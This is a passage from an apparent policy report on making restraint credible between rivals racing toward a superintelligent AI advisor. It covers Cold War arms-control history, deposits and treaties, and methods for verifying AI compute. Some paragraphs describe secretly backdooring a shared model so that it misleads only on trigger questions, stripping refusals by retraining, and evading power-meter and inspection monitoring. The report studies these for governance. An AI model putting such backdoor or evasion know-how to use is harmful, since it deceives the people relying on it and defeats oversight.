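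Reagan and Gorbachev came close to an agreement. Both were willing to keep the ABM Treaty for ten years and to eliminate at least their long-range ballistic missiles by the end of 1996. But Gorbachev wanted to confine tests of space-based defences to laboratories during those years, while Reagan wanted to allow all testing that the treaty permitted, and the two sides disagreed about what it permitted. In the final session, recorded in the US State Department's *Cold War* (1986), Reagan said the United States would make its defences available to the Soviet side after the ten years. The American draft he then read out allowed either side to deploy defences but did not mention sharing them.

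Gorbachev told reporters that Reagan's insistence on testing had caused the deadlock and that only a madman would have accepted it, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. In private he had been calmer, telling Reagan that SDI did not currently worry the Soviet Union militarily and that the Soviets would respond to a shield in some different way. He said his difficulty was explaining to his people and allies why they should disarm while the ABM Treaty was collapsing. He may have been hiding his fear, but the notes suggest that the risk of a first strike was not his only objection.

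### Was either offer sincere?

Zaidi and Dafoe think the experts behind the Acheson-Lilienthal Report believed their plan could work. Baruch's motives are less clear. Some historians regard his version as a propaganda ploy, while others think he wanted to protect the United States if the plan failed, or to keep private companies in the nuclear industry. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman would not give up American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own. A sincere negotiator could have demanded the same guarantees, but Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda.

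The Soviet counterproposal was probably no more sincere. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. The Baruch Plan might therefore have failed even with a fairer order of steps, so its failure is only weak evidence that the order was decisive.

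The evidence for Reagan's sincerity is better. An internal White House proposal from about June 1986, printed in the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, suggested that each side should watch the other's tests and then share any system that worked. Deployment would have to wait for an agreement on missile cuts. Gorbachev was not meant to read this proposal, so American officials were considering how to share the technology even in private.

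According to the National Security Archive, the American diplomat Jack Matlock thought Gorbachev made a "strategic error" in Geneva when he failed to take Reagan at his word and demand a written commitment. The Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin also thought Gorbachev had missed an opportunity. They have a point, since Gorbachev had little to lose by asking for a draft, and a refusal would have been revealing.

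Even if Reagan was completely sincere, he could not guarantee that the United States would keep his promise, because he was due to leave office in January 1989 and nobody expected it to have a shield to share by then. He joked that when he and Gorbachev met to destroy the last missiles, he would be so old that Gorbachev would not recognise him. Gorbachev would have had to rely on presidents he had never met, and on a Congress and defence industry that had promised him nothing.

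### What would have made the offers credible

An offer to share a technology gives a frightened rival a reason to hold back only if the rival can check what it will get, receive it before the balance of power shifts, and keep it if relations worsen. Neither American offer fully met any of these conditions.

The Soviet Union would have had to rely on the international authority to check that the United States was destroying its bombs. Skobeltsyn expected the United States to control any such body in practice, because it and its allies dominated the UN. Watching an American missile defence test would have shown that the American system worked, but Soviet engineers would have needed the designs and software to know that their own version would work as well. Gorbachev did not believe the United States would ever hand those over.

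The Baruch Plan had the worse timing for sharing the technology, because it left the American nuclear monopoly in place until the last stage. Reagan's plan to eliminate missiles first would have made a delay in sharing the technology less dangerous. But if Soviet factories had needed three years to build a shield from American designs, the United States could have been the only protected country during that time, and any missiles it had secretly kept would have been far more useful than hidden Soviet ones.

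The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed spreading the authority's plants across several countries so that each side would have some if the agreement failed, and Baruch kept this idea. But a country that seized a plant might still need a year to make a bomb, and until the last stage the United States would already have had bombs. A Soviet shield that depended on American parts and updates would have been even less secure, since a later president could have stopped supplying them. A treaty would not have solved this commitment problem unless the Soviet Union could manage without further American help.

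Meeting the last condition also creates a risk, because if a rival can keep something after a quarrel, it can also use it during the quarrel. Baruch feared that a government might seize the same plants that would have reassured the Soviet Union.

### Where an advisor is different

A superintelligent advisor would be easier to share quickly than a nuclear industry or a missile shield. Its owner could give a rival a copy of the weights on the day training finished, and a rival with enough chips could start asking it questions almost immediately.

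But a claim to have given up an advisor is much harder to believe than a claim to have given up a bomb, because an advisor is easy to copy. Inspectors can watch a country dismantle a bomb, and making another takes material they can monitor. An owner that deleted its advisor in front of inspectors could still have a copy on a disk in a safe.

The owner could also secretly alter the copy it shared. Soviet engineers could have tested a shared shield by firing a missile at it, but strategic advice is much harder to test. Suppose the altered advisor gives bad answers to one question in 1,000. A rival that asked 500 random questions would have about a 61% chance of finding nothing wrong, even if it could recognise every bad answer. If the bad answers appeared only when the rival asked about a war with the owner, test questions on other subjects would never reveal them. The rival could check that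 its copy was identical to the owner's, but this wouldn't rule out a better version elsewhere.

Zaidi and Dafoe point out another difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, more weapons add little, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. Sharing atomic know-how a single time could have permanently ended the American monopoly. A country with a superintelligent advisor could later build a better one, so it would have to share each new version to keep its rival level.

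## Promises of restraint and offers to share an advisor

A state that is close to finishing a superintelligent advisor could promise not to use it against its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war most plausible when a state cannot or will not make such a promise believable. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could make its restraint believable. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten another state's survival, even after gaining AI that would make this easy. Slowing AI development or letting rivals keep pace might also calm those rivals, but Patell and Guest treat these as separate strategies.

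They present restraint as self-interest. The United States would give up the option of crushing its rivals to lower the risk of a war that would do it great harm even if it won. It sometimes made a similar choice during the Cold War, when it designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

Private companies build the leading American systems, but most of the measures Patell and Guest discuss are for the government to take. The military could buy a company's system, and rivals may assume that the government controls the companies anyway. Chinese military researchers, for example, linked American state power to the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program had beaten the best human players of the board game Go.

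### Why a sincere promise may not last

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles, one of which they call the power shift problem. A penalty that would restrain the United States today might not restrain it once it had powerful AI. A fine equal to 5% of national income today would equal only 0.5% if AI made the economy ten times larger. A country that no longer needed trade or allies would also have less to fear from losing them.

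The other obstacle, the type shift problem, is that a government's intentions can change. A new president may want different things, and the same president may become more ambitious as domination becomes possible. Nobody has ever held that much power, so a government's good record under ordinary conditions is limited evidence of how it would use that power.

Patell and Guest give a condition for how much doubt a rival can tolerate. Let p be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive, c what the rival would lose by going to war, and V what it would lose if the promise failed. The rival prefers peace only if p is at most c/V.

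In the earlier two-state example, the fearful state would lose 0.5 units from war and 3.6 from a broken promise, so the limit is again about 14%. If the owner's government had a 3% chance each year of turning aggressive, the cumulative chance would reach 14% in five years.

### Four ways to pay for a promise

A state can promise restraint without meaning it, so one that wants to be believed may have to send a costly signal. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds, according to when the state incurs the cost and whether its later behaviour changes that cost.

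The two-state example shows how large the loss has to be. A working advisor raises its owner's chance of winning a war from 50% to 90%. With nine periods of benefits left, exploiting the advisor is worth about 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 units. Suppose also that the owner would lose 1 unit in a preventive war.

A sunk cost is a loss the owner takes immediately, whatever it does later, such as scrapping some useful weapons. A restrained owner would give up as much as 1 unit to avoid the war, while an aggressive owner would give up as much as 4.6, because peace also gives it the chance to exploit the advisor. An aggressive owner would therefore accept any loss that a restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from seeing an owner accept it.

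Installment costs are paid later but are just as unconditional, like the cost of maintaining a military base abroad after building it. Spreading out the payments doesn't change the calculation, because an aggressive owner would keep paying until it was ready to break its promise.

Tying hands means arranging to suffer a loss only if the promise is broken. A president might publicly vow to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the vow would damage the country's reputation. In the example, the damage would have to exceed 3.6 units. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to reputation alone could be that large. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an enemy, especially if the country gained by it. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, and a dominant United States might not care. It would still lose something by ruling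 as a tyrant when it could have prospered peacefully, but probably not enough to deter it.

Reducible costs are costs that a state pays in advance and can recover later by acting in a certain way. The usual example is a government that builds bomb shelters to show it is willing to fight, and recovers some of their cost if war comes. To show restraint, the advisor's owner would put down a deposit and get it back by not exploiting the advisor. This is more promising than reputation because it doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval, but the deposit too must be worth at least 3.6 units.

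If the penalty or deposit is large enough, an aggressive owner will still copy a well-meaning owner's signal, but it will also keep the promise, because it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. The rival never learns whether the owner is well-meaning, but it can rely on the promise anyway.

Patell and Guest find one case in which an aggressive owner would reveal that it is aggressive. It would have to fear losing its lead so much that it preferred immediate war to leaving its advantage unused. The penalty for breaking the promise would also have to be higher, at least 4.6 units here, so that fighting at once was better for the owner than promising restraint and then cheating.

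### Making the promise impossible to break

A foreclosure guarantee makes a feared future action impossible, whereas a promise only forbids it. Patell and Guest consider two versions for AI. The owner could ensure that its system lacks dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons, or that it has them but always refuses to use them. An advisor restricted in either way would give no useful answer to certain questions, even if the president asked them.

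Nobody knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. Users regularly get around developers' restrictions, and anyone who has the weights, as an advisor's owner always does, can cheaply retrain a system to drop its refusals. Rivals would have to confirm that the advisor they knew about still had its limits and that the owner had no second advisor. Both would be difficult, and any treaty on AI would raise the same problems.

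Ordinary research is also a problem, because an advisor that refused to discuss weapons might still invent a material or control system that engineers could use in a weapon. A ban broad enough to prevent this would block much useful science, which is a large part of why anyone would want an advisor.

The owner could also ask its restricted advisor to help build an unrestricted successor. Each system would therefore have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same guarantee. Patell and Guest think this would be extremely difficult and perhaps dangerous. Developers need to be able to correct mistakes in a system's goals, and someone could use the same method to make bad principles permanent.

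A more modest step would be to write respect for sovereignty into the model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave. The United States has already made that promise in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Adding it to a specification would send some signal even if officials could remove it, and a stronger one if every change had to be public. Patell and Guest also mention controls built into AI chips to prevent systems from having certain abilities, but these may take several years to develop.

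A sovereignty rule would work better for an AI that acts than for one that only advises. A system that controls drones can refuse to fly them across a border. An advisor might be asked how long a foreign port could operate without electricity, and the answer could help plan either disaster relief or a blockade. Its owner could also split a hostile plan into many innocent-looking questions and have officials combine the answers.

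### Laws, officials and diplomacy

The United States could also make the people who use its AI more accountable. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of respecting sovereignty, keeping tighter control of secret weapons programmes and giving Congress more say over a first strike.

Such laws could miss an attack with weapons derived from AI if they define conflict too narrowly. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. An attack with AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers and end within hours. Covert action is another gap, because in extraordinary circumstances the president can limit notice to eight members of Congress, and existing exceptions might keep the rest uninformed indefinitely.

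Rules about AI weapons could also backfire if foreign governments took them as a sign that such weapons were on the way. Patell and Guest think the signal would be weak enough for the benefits of restraint to outweigh this risk.

Diplomatic assurances are easy to give, so a single one proves little, but regular meetings help with the type shift problem because a rival can notice if the tone changes. But American officials would have to be consistent. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a Chinese official would probably give that at least as much weight as a private assurance.

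Patell and Guest expect each of these measures to be inadequate alone but think several together might be enough. None does much to constrain an advisor that a president consults in private. A law can require consultation before an attack, but regulating what a leader has learned about an opponent's weaknesses is much harder.

### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest sketch three more drastic measures in case ordinary ones fail. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept these measures today, and they are not sure it should.

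One option is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the advisor's owner keeps its promise. It is unclear when the third party should return the deposit. In the two-state example, it could safely return 0.4 units each period, because the remaining gain from exploiting the advisor shrinks by the same amount. But real rivalries have no final period, so an owner could wait until it had its deposit back and then attack.

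Patell and Guest suggest backing a promise with a deposit that the owner can still use while someone else holds it. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. This might work well for commercial AI, but an advisor that served only a few officials would need few chips, so the United States could keep a copy at home. Losing the chips abroad would then reduce its revenue and research capacity but leave it with the advisor.

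The size of the deposit is also a problem, because a sum that seems enormous now could be trivial after rapid growth. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But the threat of losing artefacts seems unlikely to stop a government that has a chance to dominate the world.

An owner with powerful AI might take its deposit back. If it had a 50% chance of doing so, the deposit in the example would have to exceed 7.2 units instead of 3.6. The host could reduce this danger by preparing to destroy the deposit at the first sign of an attack, so that the owner would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

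If the promise covers the use of an advisor, the host might not know when to keep the deposit. A missile strike would clearly break the promise. But the owner could also use the advisor to learn the least that its rival would accept, and so win one negotiation after another. It might gain most of the 3.6 units without doing anything that justified keeping the deposit.

Active shields, which K. Eric Drexler described in 1987, are weapons that can be used only for defence. For example, a missile might be built to fire only after its sensors detected an enemy attack. Rivals would need to be sure that the restriction was real, that such weapons made up enough of the arsenal, and that nobody could fool the sensors. The owner might want to fake an attack on itself so that it could fire first, and an enemy might try to hide a real attack so that the defences stayed locked.

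A location limit would be simpler, because a missile that disables itself in a rival's airspace only has to detect its own location. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised use, though these restrain individuals and not the whole military. Shields might reassure a rival that feared new weapons designed with the advisor's help, but they would not prevent a cyberattack planned with its help unless the restrictions also covered cyberweapons.

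Under automatic degradation, evidence of a first strike would disable some of the attacker's own assets, for example by cutting the power to its military data centres. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, UN sanctions would return automatically if a participant reported a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

An automatic penalty doesn't depend on anyone having the courage to punish a superpower, but a mistake or an enemy's forged evidence can also trigger it. With a 2% chance of a false alarm in each of nine periods, an innocent owner would have about a one-in-six chance of losing the assets at least once. Locking the assets temporarily would do less harm than destroying them, but would also deter less. The owner might still build new systems without the trigger.

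### Bargains that rely on the threat to race

Rivals could instead enforce a bargain themselves, by threatening to race if the other side breaks it. One company slowing down on its own is a weak way to start such a bargain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing laboratories. A small slowdown by one of three laboratories doesn't change the others' speed in the baseline case, but a larger one makes them slow down too. A voluntary pledge by all of them to slow down fails in the model because each would gain by speeding up again.

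Mutual slowing can last if each company would soon notice cheating and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows how a delay in detection rewards cheating. Suppose two companies agree to work at half speed, and one secretly returns to full speed. If the other takes six months to notice, the cheater gains a three-month lead, which it keeps even if its rival then races too. The agreement holds when detection is fast enough, but only if the risk of disaster is high enough compared with the profits from racing. Companies can therefore benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before they release a product.

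*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a bargain in which the leader shares knowledge and the follower stops pursuing the most powerful technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons. In the model, two states make discoveries at random, and one of these discoveries will be the breakthrough. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it passes on an older one, so the gap between the two states stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts its own research, the race resumes.

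Sharing knowledge can persuade a follower to stay out of the race when money alone would not. If the leader only paid the follower to stay out, its lead would grow until the follower could no longer threaten to catch up, and the leader could then stop paying. A follower that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to race again if the leader stops paying.

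When the prize is large, whether a deal is possible can depend on how far ahead the leader is. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both states cooperate if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one, the follower prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning, and if the lead is three or more, the leader sees no need to share. Some deals still work when the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, because the leader can share on a fixed schedule. But if bad luck leaves the leader with nothing new to share, the follower may think the leader is cheating.

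A historical example of such an offer is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons demanded access to civilian nuclear technology in return for not building bombs. About 40 countries have the ability to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Alliances and security guarantees explain part of this success, and some evidence suggests that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. The treaty is therefore better evidence that states will accept such a trade than that the trade is safe.

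The model in *The IAEA Solution* also ends when the leader makes the final breakthrough, which is when a superintelligent advisor becomes most worrying, and the bargain lets the leader keep that discovery. Until then, the follower's threat to resume racing gives the leader a reason to keep its word. Once the advisor worked, that threat would be almost worthless, and the follower would have to rely on the leader's goodwill. This kind of deal could make the period before an advisor exists safer, but it can't guarantee that the leader will share the advisor.

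### What an owner could share

An owner could share an advisor's answers, the right to ask it questions, or its weights. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests soft commitments to share the benefits of AI, on the grounds that binding ones are probably technically infeasible. An offer is more believable if the recipient can tell that it is getting the same quality as the owner, and if the owner cannot take back what it shared. The offer must also avoid giving too many parties access to a dangerous system.

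Answers are the safest thing to share. The owner could send a vaccine formula or a reactor design, which the recipient could test and the owner could not take back. But the recipient would never know which answers the owner had kept, and the owner could stop sending new ones at any time. Vaccines also do little to change the likely outcome of a war. Suppose the shared answers would be worth 1 unit to the fearful state if the advisor worked. That state should then attack if it saw more than a 19% chance that the advisor would work, a modest improvement on the 14% threshold without sharing.

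The right to ask questions is worth more, because the recipient can choose what to ask about. The owner would run the advisor on its own computers and receive questions over a network, as companies that sell access to AI do today. It could block dangerous requests and watch for misuse, so sharing access need not spread danger very far. But the owner could read the questions, so a rival government would be unlikely to ask how to protect its submarines. The rival also could not tell whether it was using the owner's best advisor or one that gave slightly worse answers.

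Remote access is easy to withdraw. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic excluded China and Russia from their main models, and the US government's export controls of June 2026 cut off foreign users overnight. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* warns that withdrawing promised benefits could leave recipients more dependent and vulnerable than before. A state that had closed its own AI programme because it expected access would be in an especially weak position.

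Stafford and Trager mention remote access as a way to compensate a follower without revealing how the technology works. Remote access would probably have the same weakness as money, since the leader's knowledge would keep growing while the follower's did not. A promise of access is therefore most believable when the follower keeps a serious programme of its own, but the leader would want the follower to give that programme up.

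Sharing the weights solves the withdrawal problem because the owner cannot recall a copy. The recipient can also question it in private. The recipient still could not rule out a hidden flaw or a better version elsewhere, but even an imperfect copy could make a large difference. If the recipient's chance of winning a war fell from 50% to 40% with the copy, instead of to 10% without it, the owner's gain from exploiting its advisor would shrink from 3.6 units to 0.9. A much smaller deposit could then cover the remaining gain.

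This is also the most dangerous option. The recipient could remove the advisor's safeguards, use its weights to build something better, or lose them to thieves. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* points out that a narrower gap can also tempt a follower to race when it would otherwise have given up. An offer the owner could not withdraw would make these risks permanent.

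An owner might place sealed chips in the recipient's country, designed to run the advisor while hiding its weights from the recipient and the recipient's questions from the owner. This would make it hard for the recipient to copy the advisor and for the owner to switch it off. The arrangement is only a possibility suggested by Patell and Guest's idea of keeping chips abroad, and each side would have to believe that the other had not tampered with the chips.

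### Would partial reassurance be enough?

Patell and Guest are more hopeful than their list of difficulties might suggest, because a rival need not be certain that it is safe. It will fear for its survival only if it believes that AI can give a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Governments will have doubts about all three.

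Suppose a rival considers each of the three beliefs 60% likely if the ones before it are true. The danger is then about 22%, which is above the 14% at which the fearful state in the example attacks. If a sovereignty rule, better oversight and regular talks reduced the probability of the last belief from 60% to 35%, the danger would fall to about 13%. The rival would then no longer have a reason to start a war, even though it would still see a 35% chance that a dominant United States would turn on it.

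Rivals might also expect an American lead to be temporary. If the advantage would last only three periods, exploiting it would be worth 1.2 units, so a deposit would only have to exceed that amount. A promise that held for a few years could be enough if the rival used the time to finish its own advisor. The owner would find this less reassuring if it expected the rival to show no restraint in return.

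Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend deterrence by sabotage, think states cannot trust such promises. They argue that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, and that other states could consider a bid for dominance an act of war. A country with a weak AI programme might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja ignore the possibility that states could deliberately build trust.

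Hendrycks and Khoja are right about bare assurances, and Patell and Guest largely agree with them on this point. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is weaker against a large deposit or a shared copy of the weights, which would change what the owner could gain or what the rival could do. It is also weaker if the rival only has to be persuaded not to start a war.

Preventing sabotage would take much more reassurance than preventing war, because the fearful state would lose less by sabotage. If it could stop the advisor for good while losing only 0.1 units, it should do so whenever the danger was above about 3%. The measures that reduced the danger from 22% to 13% would prevent a war in this example but leave a strong case for sabotage. The real threshold could be much higher, because sabotage that only delayed the project would be worth less and the owner might retaliate. A government that announced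 its restraint and saw its data centres fail a month later might conclude that restraint had achieved nothing, even though it may have prevented a missile attack by the same rival.

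## A draft treaty and the problem of verification

A promise of restraint is easier to believe if both sides accept the same limits and each can check the other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of a possible treaty, with a commentary on each article. The drafters work at MIRI and want to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, because they think it could kill everyone. Their worry differs from the fear that a rival will succeed, but a treaty that kept everyone from building superintelligence would also keep a rival from having a superintelligent advisor.

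### What the draft would limit

The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developers could do smaller runs freely. They could also keep using existing models, but give them at most 10²³ operations of further training.

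The draft also limits hardware. Owners would have to keep any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the upper limit in about three hours.

Better training methods would weaken these limits over time. The drafters cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 1.2 × 10²² in four years. The draft therefore bans research on more efficient training and better AI chips. It also bans research on training one system across many scattered sites, since a hundred clusters of 16 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in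 about a week if they worked together perfectly.

The United States and China would govern the treaty through an Executive Council, and each would have a veto. A country leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and then give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The drafters mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each government permanently shut down the other's chips. Such switches would come close to a foreclosure guarantee, at least for the chips both sides knew about.

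### Two claims to check

Verifying such a treaty means checking that known data centres stay within the limits and that there are no hidden ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cheat will choose whichever kind of violation is harder to detect. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a forbidden run in a known data centre but only a 40% chance of finding a hidden one. A careful cheat then faces a 40% chance of detection, and better monitoring of the known sites would not raise it.

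### Finding the chips

Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Governments would have to look for small clusters through sales records, compulsory reports, informants and police work.

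Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory, because very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Existing chips are a bigger problem. The drafters estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ limit in 12 days.

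The draft gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the 16-chip limit, but its timetable allows until the second year to find the smallest ones. Each government would also search its own territory, and one with a secret project might not search hard for it.

A country that suspected another of violating the treaty could request a challenge inspection. The accused country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Other countries could treat a refusal as evidence of cheating, as Baker and colleagues suggest, but they still would not know what inspectors would have found.

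Inspections were also a sticking point in the negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year still allowed underground tests because these were hard to detect. An AI treaty might have to exempt small clusters for the same reason, which would be a serious gap if a small cluster could run an advisor.

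### Checking known data centres

Inspectors in a known data centre could count the chips, install cameras and seal the equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already does similar work at nuclear sites, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Recruiting inspectors who understand AI would be harder. According to AMC Insights (2026), IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspection rules would also need constant revision, whereas those for chemical weapons have changed little since 1997.

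To check a declared training run, inspectors could ask for its code, data and saved intermediate versions. They would then repeat randomly chosen segments on computers they trusted and compare the results. If 5% of the segments were false, repeating 50 of them would give about a 92% chance of catching at least one. Baker and colleagues warn that an owner might construct false records that pass this test, so inspectors would need other tests too. Repeating declared work also would not detect work the owner never declared.

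Power meters could help inspectors detect undeclared training. During training, thousands of chips usually calculate and exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether a meter outside the chips could detect training hidden among the ordinary work of answering users. The method caught most hidden runs within a day. The best attempt to evade it remained undetected after a day about one time in seven, but needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model. On the same chips, a 30-day run would therefore take 58 days, which gives inspectors more time to notice it.

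This result is promising, but it applies only to synchronized training at sites with a meter. Researchers are also trying finer measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current in Nvidia's H200 chips, including some made while training was hidden in declared work.

Small verification errors matter a great deal at large sites. If inspectors could account for only 95% of the work in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the remaining 5% would equal the output of 5,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in just over two days.

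Another approach is to monitor the data entering and leaving a computing cluster. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping every wire that carries information between the cluster and the outside world. The taps would record a short mathematical fingerprint of the data. An auditor could later demand the original data, confirm that it matched the fingerprint, and have a secure facility check whether it complied with the rules. The owner could not substitute different data without changing the fingerprint.

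Each government would worry that the other's spies had tampered with the monitoring equipment. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, rivals are unlikely ever to agree on a chip they both trust. The proposed solution is a passive optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light in a cable so that each side can read the same signal with its own chips. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The engineering company Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, describes a pilot system it is building that combines network taps with repeated computation. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a fuller design that could use off-the-shelf parts but has not yet been built.

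*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify the use of data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Verification would require special-purpose hardware and a data centre that both sides had inspected, and governments could not improvise either during a crisis.

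### Chips that enforce the rules

AI chips could also record the work they do. Nvidia, Huawei and other companies have developed or announced security features that can protect data while a chip is using it and certify which program produced a result. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a hostile government. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own features of this kind and those of its competitor AMD.

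*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a separate "guarantee processor" that could certify what the AI chip had done and restrict what it did next. A secure enclosure would protect the hardware from tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares designs ranging from software changes to custom hardware, and finds a trade-off between security and speed of deployment. Governments would also have to trust the devices, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) treats that trust as a requirement that engineering alone can't meet.

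This technology could also help with hidden clusters. If every chip needed regular permission to keep working, a stolen or concealed one would eventually become useless. But this would require control of the factories, and older chips would still work without permission. Scher and colleagues think secure chip controls need another two to five years of development, followed by more time to manufacture or retrofit the chips.

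### Spies and whistleblowers

People who know about a secret project may report it even if monitoring equipment misses it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computing. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance per year of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it within a year is about 87% if 200 people know and 18% if 20 do. Baker and colleagues expect this method to become less reliable as AI does more of the research and fewer people need to know.

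The draft would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and both countries would keep using satellites and other intelligence methods. The treaty's technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both governments, since neither is likely to rely on an international agency's conclusions.

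The methods are at very different stages:

| Method | What it mainly checks | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, sales records and spying | Hidden clusters | Available now, but weak against small sites |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Known data centres | Routine at nuclear sites, not yet adapted to AI |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Both | Quick to set up, reliability unknown |
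| Power meters | Undeclared training at known sites | Tested by researchers |
| Network taps and repeated computation | Known data centres | Designs and an early pilot |
| Secure guarantee processors | Both | Probably years away |

### Why a finished advisor could escape

The 16-chip limit is meant to stop training, but a finished advisor might run on fewer chips than that. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and a system with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up only 1,000 of them.

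As a rough rule, such a system needs two operations per weight to read or write each fragment of a word. At a tenth of their top speed, the 16 chips could process about 68 million fragments a day. If a hard question took a million fragments of reasoning, the advisor could answer about 68 a day, plenty for a small group of officials. The chips would use about 11 kilowatts, too little for a satellite to detect. Nobody knows how large a superintelligent advisor would be, but even one ten times this size would need only a few hundred chips.

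The advisor's weights would fit on an ordinary one-terabyte disk, which inspectors might never find. Network taps would not help much either, because an official could read an answer on a screen, memorise it and walk out of the building.

The most useful checks would therefore have to come before or during training, when the project still needed a large cluster. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one dangerously. If governments waited until a dangerous system existed, they would also have to monitor how people used AI, which would be far more intrusive. The draft assumes that no such system exists yet. In August 2025, according to the drafters, existing systems did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. That assumption is harder to defend now that AI companies reportedly have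 much stronger unreleased systems.

Even perfect monitoring from the day the treaty began could not rule out that a rival had already trained an advisor. A government that suspected this might refuse to stop its own research, or demand to search sites that no rival would open to inspectors.

### Inspection can reveal secrets and targets

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost the same, so an inspector would need to see the code and data to tell them apart. AI is also part of so many weapons and businesses that this access would expose secrets unrelated to the treaty. Nuclear inspections pose less of this risk because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's conventional forces. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that the idea of an "IAEA for AI" is fundamentally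 flawed.

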